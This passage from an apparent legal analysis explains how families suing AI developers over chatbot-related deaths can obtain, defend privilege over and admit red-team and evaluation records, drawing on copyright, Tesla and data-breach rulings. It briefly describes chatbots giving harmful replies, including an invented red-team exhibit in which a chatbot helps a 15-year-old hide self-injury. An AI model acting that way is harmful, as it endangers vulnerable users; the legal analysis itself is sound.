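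The request should also cover informal writing. In March 2026, the judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). A tester's private notes on a worrying conversation are no different in principle.

### Objections on relevance and burden

The developer has 30 days to respond in either court system, and usually objects to much of the request. Under federal Rule 26(b)(1), a party may obtain any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the case, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. The access factor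 strongly favours a bereaved family, which cannot get the transcripts anywhere else.

California's discovery test is broader as written. Section 2017.010 of its Code of Civil Procedure allows discovery of anything relevant to the subject of the suit that is itself admissible or seems "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Under the next section, the judge must limit discovery if its burden, expense or intrusiveness clearly outweighs the likelihood that it will lead to admissible evidence. The state's Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017) that a party objecting to the burden must support the objection with evidence, not just state that a search would be difficult.

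The most important ruling on AI data concerns chat logs. The news publishers in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* wanted a sample of 20 million stored conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. The judge found that OpenAI had not explained why removing those details and the existing protective order were inadequate to protect privacy. The order also relied on *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case in which the court had directed Anthropic to produce a whole sample of five million records.

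OpenAI had a respectable argument. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the *Concord* judge never had to decide the question, because Anthropic had itself offered to produce the five million records unfiltered. It added that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. In its memorandum of 24 November 2025, OpenAI said the publishers had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations could bear on verbatim copying. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations out of 20 million.

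Judge Stein nevertheless upheld the order in January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the court reasoned that conversations that copy nothing could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. It also found that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls are secretly recorded, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The court took three protections into account: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied.

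A plaintiff in an injury case can use this ruling to ask for a similar sample, which would include the harmless conversations needed to calculate a failure rate. The sample would have to be large. If ChatGPT mishandled one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no example, while 20 million would contain about 200. OpenAI would have good grounds to resist, since conversations about suicide are far more sensitive than requests for a news article, and a distinctive life story can identify someone even after their name is removed.

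If a court will order the production of 20 million users' chats, a developer will struggle to argue that its own red-team log is too burdensome or too private to produce. A thousand test transcripts take up a few megabytes, and most contain no real person's private information. The privacy point is weaker for the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI describes as representing real ChatGPT traffic. Any prompts taken from users' conversations would need identifying details removed, as the chats did.

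In March 2026 the same court ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, which ChatGPT had generated before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected text. By the same reasoning, a family could ask for logs or tests from before and after a change to the self-harm safeguards. But the court refused the publishers' closest request to one for test records, which asked OpenAI to produce its evaluations of copied text from after the suit began, or at least to list them as privileged. The refusal was without prejudice, so the publishers can ask again, but it is safer for a plaintiff to start by requesting tests from before the lawsuit.

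### Protective orders and supervised access

Before exchanging any documents, the parties usually agree on a protective order that sets levels of confidentiality. Ordinary confidential documents may go to the plaintiff and to expert witnesses, while the most sensitive go only to outside lawyers and to experts the developer has had a chance to object to. For an AI developer, the top level might include the system prompt, the grader's instructions, and attack prompts that still work on current models.

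Security objections tend to affect how a plaintiff sees the material more than whether the plaintiff sees it at all. In January 2025 a California federal judge ordered OpenAI to give a GPT-4 training dataset to the lawyers for a group of authors, rejecting its argument that this posed too many security problems, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. In the New York litigation, OpenAI instead offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the training data on laptops it supplied. The publishers later complained that getting the searches to work took dozens of emails and calls and many flights across the country.

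A sandbox is still the most realistic way to test a snapshot. Both Rule 34 and California's statute allow a party to "test" or "sample" electronic information, so the family has a legal basis for asking to run the model without taking the weights away. The protocol should fix the settings in advance, allow enough repeated runs to give a reliable rate, and let the expert keep every output. It should also stop the developer from reading the expert's prompts as they are typed, because the prompts would reveal the family's strategy. The magistrate judge in *Concord* accepted that the publishers had a similar need for privacy while searching Anthropic's records.

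### Questioning the people who ran the tests

Documents rarely explain why a team tested one thing and dropped another, but a plaintiff can ask the testers in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. Useful questions include who wrote the prompts, how long the longest conversation ran, what the team wanted to test but had no time for, and who read the results before launch.

The plaintiff can also question the company itself. Under federal Rule 30(b)(6), the plaintiff lists topics, and the company must choose a witness and prepare that person to testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out. California requires the company to produce whoever is "most qualified" on each topic. The company's witness is supposed to have found out who approved a decision, for example, even if an individual tester wouldn't know.

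A developer may wrongly deny that it can search its records. In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July, news publishers suing OpenAI allege that it told the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its training data or output logs for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, had signed a declaration to that effect about the logs in May 2025. After Monaco's first deposition, the court found that the witness was ill prepared and had been wrongly prevented from answering relevant questions, and it ordered a second deposition. This took place in April 2026, six weeks after fact discovery closed. The publishers say it revealed that OpenAI could run such searches and had already run some. Most of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the accusation.

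OpenAI opposes the news outlets' sanctions motion. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), the company says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery and calls the motion an "end run" around proving the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Whoever is right, a family's lawyers should depose the company early about what it can search, store and retrieve, before they accept an estimate of the burden.

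Chief executives are harder to depose. California's Court of Appeal held in *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992) that a plaintiff should normally start with lower-level staff unless the executive has unique or superior personal knowledge. If documents support the Raines' allegation that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more testing, that exception would apply. Tech Justice Law Project notes that the court found the coordinated California cases to be complex litigation, so plaintiffs there aren't bound by the state's usual seven-hour limit on a deposition.

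### Subpoenas to outside evaluators

Developers send models to outside testers, who may keep their own prompts, transcripts and emails. A plaintiff can subpoena these even though the tester isn't a party to the suit. Under federal Rule 45, the subpoena can require documents and testimony, normally within 100 miles of where the person lives or works. The local federal court settles disputes over the subpoena. A California plaintiff who needs records from another state gets a matching subpoena there, under a uniform procedure that nearly every state has adopted.

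A confidentiality clause in an evaluator's access agreement doesn't by itself block a subpoena, though it may require the evaluator to notify the developer, who can then object. Rule 45 lets a judge protect an expert not hired by anyone in the suit from having to disclose information, if the information comes from a study that no party requested. A university group that tested GPT-4o on its own initiative could rely on this protection, but a contractor OpenAI paid to test it could not, because OpenAI is a party. The judge may still order an independent group to comply if the plaintiff shows a substantial need and pays reasonable compensation.

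The best-known evaluators may not have the records a family needs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o credits METR and Apollo Research with outside assessments, but they examined whether the model could act autonomously or scheme against its developers. The more than 100 outside red-teamers are more likely to have tried self-harm prompts, so the family should ask OpenAI for their names and contracts in its first document request. Records from government testers are harder to get. A state court generally can't force a US federal agency to comply, so the plaintiff has to apply under the agency's own rules. Requests to Britain go through the Hague Evidence Convention, and British courts will order the production only of particular documents identified in the request.

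OpenAI has asked a US judge to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada, arguing that a California court cannot subpoena the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The argument is fair for evidence about causation but much weaker for evidence about testing, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

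### When records are late or missing

California and federal courts both require the lawyers to try to resolve a discovery dispute themselves first. If they fail, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel. In California, the plaintiff must show good cause for each category of documents and must usually file within 45 days of the developer's verified response, or lose the right to compel a further response. Federal rules set no fixed period, so the deadline depends on the judge's schedule.

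A motion to compel is little use against a company that says it no longer has the data. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* faced this problem. In 2019, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring another person. Tesla claimed it could not find data about the crash. According to Electrek (2025), which had the trial transcripts, the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash.

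The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. According to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, the hacker opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's memory and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Working from a copy was sensible because switching on the original unit within reach of the internet might have changed its contents.

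Electrek treats the episode as a cover-up. The marking for deletion is weaker evidence of that than it sounds, because the units' standard practice at the time was to upload crash data and then mark the car's own copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Tesla's statement that it could not find the file is harder to explain, because its server had received a copy.

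Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla, and that the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Condon's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) describes Tesla's motion to throw out the verdict, which argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury, partly by bringing up Elon Musk. The verdict should not be attributed to the missing data. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) discussed the data at length, but neither suggested that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

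The case shows AI plaintiffs the value of tracing copies. One test run may leave copies of a file on an engineer's machine and in cloud storage, a row on a dashboard, and requests in the grader model's logs. When a developer says the transcripts are gone, the plaintiff should ask a witness to describe each step the data went through, then request the copy from each step. Recovering a copy also takes the data outside Rule 37(e), which applies only to data that nobody can restore or replace. But a family suing over a chatbot can't expect a hacker's help, because they have no wrecked control unit for one to examine.

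### Making the records public

A protective order covers documents while the parties exchange them, but once a lawyer files a document with the court, the public can claim access to it. Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal a document attached to a motion that is closely tied to the merits, and only "good cause" for most discovery motions. California state courts require an overriding interest, a substantial probability of harm without sealing, and an order no broader than necessary, but they exempt papers filed with discovery motions from these requirements. A red-team log attached to a motion to compel may stay confidential for years, until someone relies on it at summary judgment or trial.

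The one confirmed unsealing order in the ChatGPT injury cases came on 3 December 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge suits. OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found no specific, compelling reasons to do so and called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because press coverage had already made many of the conversations known. The judge ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages with advice on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to propose a narrow way of sealing those passages.

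OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the Canadian police investigation as reasons for sealing. Judge Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The judge also rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact sexual content that might involve a minor, because she considered ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor central to the case.

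These were a user's conversations, not test records, and much of their content was already public. A developer has better arguments for sealing an unpublished red-team log, particularly if the attacks in it still work. Going by the treatment of the weapons passages, a judge might redact the working attacks and release the testers' findings. A request to seal the whole log would probably fare as badly as OpenAI's did here.

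### The European route

Courts in most European Union countries do not order American-style discovery, so claimants have traditionally had to prove a defect with the evidence they already had. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, introduces a disclosure rule for the products it covers. Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such rule. A chatbot launched earlier may come under the new directive if its maker later modifies it substantially, for example through an update.

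Under Article 9, the claimant must first present facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. The court must then be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must take trade secrets into account and can restrict who sees the documents. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a family facing thousands of raw transcripts. The defendant may also ask for evidence from the claimant, and a chatbot's maker will want the user's medical history.

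Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A European judge need not find any intent to hide evidence, whereas an American judge must do so before imposing the most severe measures under Rule 37(e). But the presumption covers only the defect, so the family would still have to prove injury and causation. Article 10 can also help with causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely.

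Article 9 covers only evidence that a party has "at its disposal". The directive contains no express duty to preserve evidence before a claim, so a developer that routinely deleted its transcripts may argue that it has nothing to disclose. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of their testing and evaluation results, though this documentation may contain only summaries. Article 9 also applies only to the parties, so a claimant who wants an outside evaluator's files must rely on national procedure. A European family can also ask for discovery in the United States, where section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows a federal district court to order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case.

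The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, but it is unclear how many states will meet the deadline. If a state misses it, settled EU law doesn't let an individual enforce the directive directly against a private company. A judge there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. If the country has no disclosure rule that can be interpreted this way, the family's only claim might be against the state for transposing the directive late.

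## Claiming and contesting privilege over test records

A developer can withhold even a clearly relevant test record if a privilege covers it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The privilege is absolute, so a family's need for the document cannot overcome it, however great. But it protects only what was communicated, not the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer that the chatbot had drafted a goodbye letter may refuse to describe that conversation in a deposition, but must still answer a question about what the chatbot wrote.

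Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because of litigation. Federal judges protect opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's impressions and theories, almost completely. The rest is fact work product, which an opponent can obtain by showing a substantial need and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, as Inside Class Actions explains in *A Closer Look* (2026). If a developer's lawyers test a model after a death and the company then deletes that snapshot of the model, the family would have a strong case for seeing any results that count as fact work product, because nobody could repeat the test.

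The San Francisco cases follow California's rules, which are mostly better for developers than the federal rules. California protects a lawyer's work product even when no lawsuit is expected, but the lawyer or someone assisting the lawyer, not the client, must produce it. The state's Supreme Court held in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) that a judge generally may not read a communication with a lawyer to decide whether it is privileged. In a federal injury suit under state law, the judge applies the state's attorney-client rules and the federal work-product rules.

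### Would the company have run the test anyway?

Most federal work-product disputes are about whether the company would have produced the document in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. If so, the document is an ordinary business record, and the company must prove otherwise to protect it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, applied this test generously in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena (Torf)* (2004). It protected an environmental consultant's documents that were also used for a government-supervised clean-up, because their legal purpose could not be separated from the clean-up purpose.

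Routine pre-launch red-teaming fails the anticipation-of-litigation test. The developer red-teams every major model, uses the results to decide on release, and publishes a summary in the system card. Nobody has died or threatened to sue, and a general awareness that chatbots attract lawsuits is not enough. The developer could have its law firm hire the red-teamers, but that would probably change little in federal court. The argument is better in California's courts, because no lawsuit has to be in view. However, when an employee's report to a lawyer serves several purposes, California judges look for the dominant purpose (*D.I. Chadbourne v. Superior Court*, 1964), and the product team would still need the results to launch.

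A test that counsel orders after a death has the strongest claim to protection. The lawyers might choose some of the dead user's messages, vary them in ways that bear on causation, and have an engineer send them to the model snapshot. A lawsuit is likely by then, and the choice of prompts reflects the lawyers' legal theory. The family can still contest the claim, because a responsible developer would want to know why its chatbot failed even if nobody could sue. If the product team uses the results to repair the safeguards, the family will argue that the test was an ordinary incident review that lawyers directed in name only.

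Copying a routine test to counsel doesn't make the test privileged. If an engineer emails a thousand transcripts to the legal department and asks whether the company has to warn users, privilege covers the question and the answer but not the transcripts, which the family can get from the evaluation team's own files. Labeling a record as legal doesn't help much either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, an employee who was not a lawyer had changed an entry's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW" and added comments. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the comments unprivileged because the employee was only carrying out a business compliance policy. A launch memo is harder to classify, since lawyers may have advised on parts of it. A judge would probably order the company to produce it with the legal advice blacked out.

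### The data-breach reports

No court appears to have ruled on a privilege claim over an AI developer's safety tests. The closest precedents concern companies that brought in security firms, through their lawyers, to find out how hackers had got into their systems. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, involved a bank. *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), decided by Judge Boasberg, involved a law firm that a former client had sued over the theft of his confidential data. *Another Court Limits Discovery Protections for Digital Forensic Investigations* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021) describes the third case, in which Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost its privilege claim.

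| Case | Who commissioned the report | Who received it | Why the court ordered production |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capital One* (2020) | The bank and its outside lawyers, from Mandiant | The lawyers first, then the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant | Mandiant had already agreed to do the same work for business reasons |
| *Clark Hill* (2021) | The firm's outside lawyers, from Duff & Phelps | Lawyers, the firm's leaders, IT staff and the FBI | It was the only full investigation, and it included pages of security advice |
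| *Rutter's* (2021) | The company's outside lawyers, from Kroll | Rutter's itself | The company did not yet expect a lawsuit when it engaged Kroll |

Capital One had kept Mandiant under contract since 2015 to respond to security incidents. After Capital One confirmed in July 2019 that hackers had taken data, the bank, its law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement, which listed the same services on the same payment terms but put the lawyers in charge. The bank first paid from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled the payments from that budget as legal expenses. The magistrate judge accepted that lawsuits were very likely when Mandiant began work, but still ordered the bank to produce Mandiant's report. The district judge upheld the order on 25 June 2020 because Capital One had not shown that Mandiant would have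 written a different report without the lawyers.

The timing mattered more in Rutter's case. The company learned of a possible breach on 29 May 2019 and hired a law firm that day to advise on its duty to notify people, and Kroll started work the next day, according to McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim*. Kroll's contract described the task as finding out "whether unauthorized activity" had compromised sensitive data. The court took this to mean that Rutter's was not sure a breach had happened, as Data Protection Report explains in *Another one bites the dust* (2021). A developer that brings in testers to find out whether its chatbot said something dangerous would be in the same position. Oddly, the rule gives a company that investigates early a weaker claim to secrecy than one that waits until someone threatens to sue.

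No appeals court appears to have reversed any of these rulings, but none binds a judge in California. Some companies have won, including Experian, the credit-reporting company. In 2017 a federal court in California protected Mandiant's report on a breach at Experian, partly because Experian had kept the full report from its own incident response team. These breach reports are most like an AI developer's review of an incident after someone has been hurt. Pre-launch tests should be easier to obtain than any of these reports, since nothing has yet happened for anyone to sue over.

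### Running two investigations

Capital One argued that the ruling was unworkable because it would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on retainer. The district judge answered in a footnote that a company could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. The model was a 2015 ruling about the retailer Target, which had set up one investigation to learn how hackers got in and another to inform its lawyers. The court protected the second investigation, and Target handed over the results of the first.

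Clark Hill said it had done the same, with eSentire, its usual security vendor, handling the business track. Boasberg found little evidence of this. The firm had no sworn statement that eSentire had looked into the cause, and no record of any investigative work by eSentire after 14 September 2017, the day Duff & Phelps arrived. The firm had also refused to answer written questions about the attack, saying that everything it understood about it came from its lawyers and their consultants. That answer was meant to protect the information, but it helped prove that there had been no other investigation.

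A developer that wanted two truly separate investigations would have its safety team rerun the failed conversation, write up the cause and fix it. The law firm would hire its own experts under a new contract, pay them from the legal budget, and keep their report from the product team. The family would get the safety team's report, which should contain most of the facts. If that report is suspiciously thin, a judge may doubt the arrangement. Capital One produced a short internal report as evidence of a parallel investigation, and the judge found nothing to suggest that Mandiant would have written anything similar for the bank.

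The arrangement works worst when the lawyers' experts find a dangerous failure that the safety team missed. If the lawyers pass it on, they give the family an argument that the test had a business purpose. If they keep it to themselves, the chatbot goes on making the mistake, and the company will be in a far worse position if another user dies. Few people know how to run tests on an old snapshot, so the same engineers may also end up working on both tracks, and a plaintiff can question them about what they saw. The practice makes more sense for a bank's stolen records than for a product still talking to millions of people. (A later section covers research on how privilege affects security work.)

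### A privilege for self-criticism

Some defendants have argued for a self-critical analysis privilege, which doesn't depend on a lawyer's involvement. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. refused to let a patient's estate see the minutes of hospital staff meetings about the patient's care, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other frankly if their remarks could be used in a malpractice suit. USLegal's *Self-Critical-Analysis Privilege Law and Legal Definition* traces the proposed privilege to this case and adds that most courts have refused to apply it.

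Courts that consider the self-critical analysis privilege often use a four-part test, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts set out in *Block Island Fishing Inc* (2018), drawing on the Ninth Circuit. First, the document must come from a party's critical analysis of itself. Second, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information. Third, discovery must be likely to stop that flow. Fourth, the party must have written the document expecting it to stay confidential, and must have kept it confidential. A red-team log would pass the first two parts. The third is much harder to meet, because developers have many reasons to test even if the records are discoverable.

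The Ninth Circuit relied on that kind of reasoning in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). An injured seaman asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and the trial court held most of them privileged. The cruise company then used the order to refuse to say who had investigated or repaired leaks in a piece of deck equipment. The appeals court reversed, holding that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover voluntary routine safety reviews, because companies have plenty of incentives to look for hazards and seldom expect such reviews to stay secret. The reasoning applies almost exactly to pre-launch red teaming, because a developer that gave up testing would release worse models and invite negligence claims.

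*Dowling* left some room to argue that the self-critical analysis privilege covers investigations after an accident, but in *Union Pacific Railroad v. Mower* (2000) the Ninth Circuit noted that it had never recognised the privilege.

California courts do not recognize a privilege for candid self-evaluation. In *Cloud v. Superior Court*, Epstein (1996) considered a sex-discrimination suit against Litton Industries, a federal contractor. Federal regulations required Litton to write candid reviews of its own employment practices, and the trial court had refused on public policy grounds to order their disclosure. The Court of Appeal rejected the privilege because California courts cannot create privileges that no statute provides, according to LexPlug's *Cloud v. Superior Court*. That rule comes from section 911 of the Evidence Code, which is still in force, and no later decision appears to have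 departed from *Cloud*. Litton's reviews were compulsory, so a developer could not avoid the ruling by showing that a law required its tests. It would need a statute that protects safety data, which a later section discusses.

### Tests by the plaintiff's side

Plaintiffs' lawyers also test chatbots, and the developer will want to see their failed attempts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors who accuse the company of training on their books had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books, and they attached the successful summaries to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs, including the failures, and for the account details of the people who ran the tests. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to comply. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), he rejected the argument that OpenAI could recreate the tests, because OpenAI would need the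 exact prompts and settings.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned that order on 8 August 2024. Illman had treated the failed tests as bare facts, but lawyers had written the prompts, and their choices reflected their opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). The prompts were therefore opinion work product, and OpenAI had shown no compelling need for them. The plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint. By April 2026 the case had moved to New York and was in discovery, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), and no later ruling appears to have changed the decision.

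Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed it, with more hesitation, in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The music publishers had disclosed the 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs they relied on. Anthropic argued, correctly as a matter of statistics, that these would prove little about how easily its chatbot reproduces lyrics if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts. The judge called waiver a close question and refused Anthropic's request as too broad, but left it free to seek facts behind specific claims later. A family's lawyers who use their own tests to show that ChatGPT *can* give dangerous advice should be able to withhold their failed prompts, but they should expect to hand them over if they claim that it *often* does.

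An expert witness has less protection from disclosure than a lawyer. On 18 May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ordered the disclosure of prompts that an expert had used to narrow down a set of documents, because the prompts were part of the expert's method (Arnold & Porter, *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery*, 2026). The argument for disclosure is stronger when the prompts are the whole experiment. Lawyers can explore first with a consultant who will not testify, then have the testifying expert run a fixed protocol that the lawyers are willing to disclose in full.

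Parents who question the chatbot themselves take a greater risk. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were neither privileged nor work product, partly because no lawyer had directed them. A Michigan court had just protected similar material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff had no lawyer. The two rulings are hard to reconcile on work product, since the federal civil rule expressly covers documents a party prepares for itself, although Arnold & Porter considers them consistent. Until an appeals court settles the matter, a family is safer leaving the testing to its lawyers.

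Developers can also use *Tremblay*. If OpenAI's lawyers write prompts to find out how GPT-4o would have answered Adam Raine, those prompts have the same claim to protection as the plaintiffs' prompts in *Tremblay*. The company could not then show jurors only the reassuring answers and withhold everything else on the subject, because a party that relies on part of its work product waives protection for as much of the rest as fairness requires.

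### When lawyers edit the research

Privilege does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. The leading recent dispute over this crime-fraud exception concerns research at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over alleged harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four internal documents and then demanded them back as privileged. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending related suits, and contain messages in which its researchers relay its lawyers' advice.

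In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the documents and, on 23 October 2025, ordered Meta to produce them. In two of them, according to the order, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about Meta's knowledge of teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly did not decide whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or misconduct.

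Williams rejected the District's separate argument that Meta had waived privilege by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research. A company waives privilege by revealing particular legal advice, not by talking about the subject of that advice. So an AI developer's public assurances about its safety tests will not, by themselves, waive privilege over its lawyers' emails.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate" discussions with lawyers and said that nobody had deleted any findings (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). The order still stands because Williams refused to reconsider it and the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene on 16 July 2026. The appeals court said it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out the finding of fraud (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep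 documents confidential*, 2026), so its decision does not endorse that finding.

A federal magistrate judge in California, Peter Kang, examined the same four documents and reached the opposite result. The order is dated 18 May 2026 (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). Kang agreed that privilege cannot cover advice to destroy evidence, but found that Meta had destroyed none. It had kept the earlier versions of the study and the slides, so the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones and find every change. According to Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026), Kang ordered Meta to produce those versions and left the plaintiffs free to try again if any turned out not to exist. Kang also pointed out that D.C. law defines the exception differently. California's statute mentions only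 crime and fraud, whereas the D.C. version that Williams relied on extends to other serious misconduct.

Kang's solution is sensible for edited documents, and a family suing an AI developer should ask for every saved version of a test plan, report or launch memo. But it doesn't help when lawyers persuaded a team not to run a test, because there is no earlier version to compare.

At an August 2026 hearing in the federal social media cases, Meta tried to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and not privileged, but she refused to rule on all the communications at once and found one exhibit fully protected, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). By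 that reasoning, a lawyer's note telling red-teamers to drop a line of questioning might be discoverable in federal court. The families in San Francisco can't count on the same result, because California's privilege rules govern the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Judge Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in the state social media litigation, and Gonzalez Rogers attributed the difference to those rules.

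## Getting test results admitted at trial

A family that defeats the developer's privilege claims can read the test records, but jurors will see them only if the judge admits them. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern the federal suits, and California's Evidence Code governs the San Francisco cases. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's safety tests are admissible at trial, so any prediction has to rely on cases about other products.

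An invented exhibit shows how the rules work. Two months before launch, a developer's red team played troubled teenagers in 400 long conversations with a near-final version of a chatbot. A language model graded the replies. The red team reported a failure rate of 15 percent, because 60 conversations contained a reply that broke the company's self-harm policy. In one of the report's three sample transcripts, the chatbot helps a 15-year-old girl hide her injuries from her mother. Beside that transcript a tester has written, "We can't ship this. Some kid is going to get hurt." Eight months after the launch, a 16-year-old user died, and his parents now offer the report at trial.

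### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The report easily meets this standard unless the developer can show that the red team tested a system too different from the one the boy used. If engineers retrained the model between the test and the launch, the parents will need a witness or a document to show that the launched model still had the weakness.

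The developer can also compare the 400 conversations to other accidents. In a product case, a plaintiff can tell jurors about other people's accidents only after showing that they happened in substantially similar circumstances. Judges apply this requirement strictly when the accidents are meant to prove a defect, and more loosely when they are meant only to prove that the company had notice of a danger. The parents should therefore pick sample conversations that resemble their son's in subject and length.

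Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code is much the same. The developer will argue that jurors will take 15 percent as the failure rate for ordinary users, although the testers were trying to make the chatbot fail. It will also argue that the tester's comment will make jurors want to punish the company. The parents will answer that prejudice is unfair only if it leads jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as anger, and that the comment is alarming because a professional whose job was to assess the danger found it alarming.

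The parents would probably win this argument. The word "substantially" favours admission, and the judge can deal with the misleading percentage by telling jurors how the testers chose their prompts. The judge might limit the number of transcripts read aloud, or cut the comment's second sentence if the developer does not dispute that it knew of the risk.

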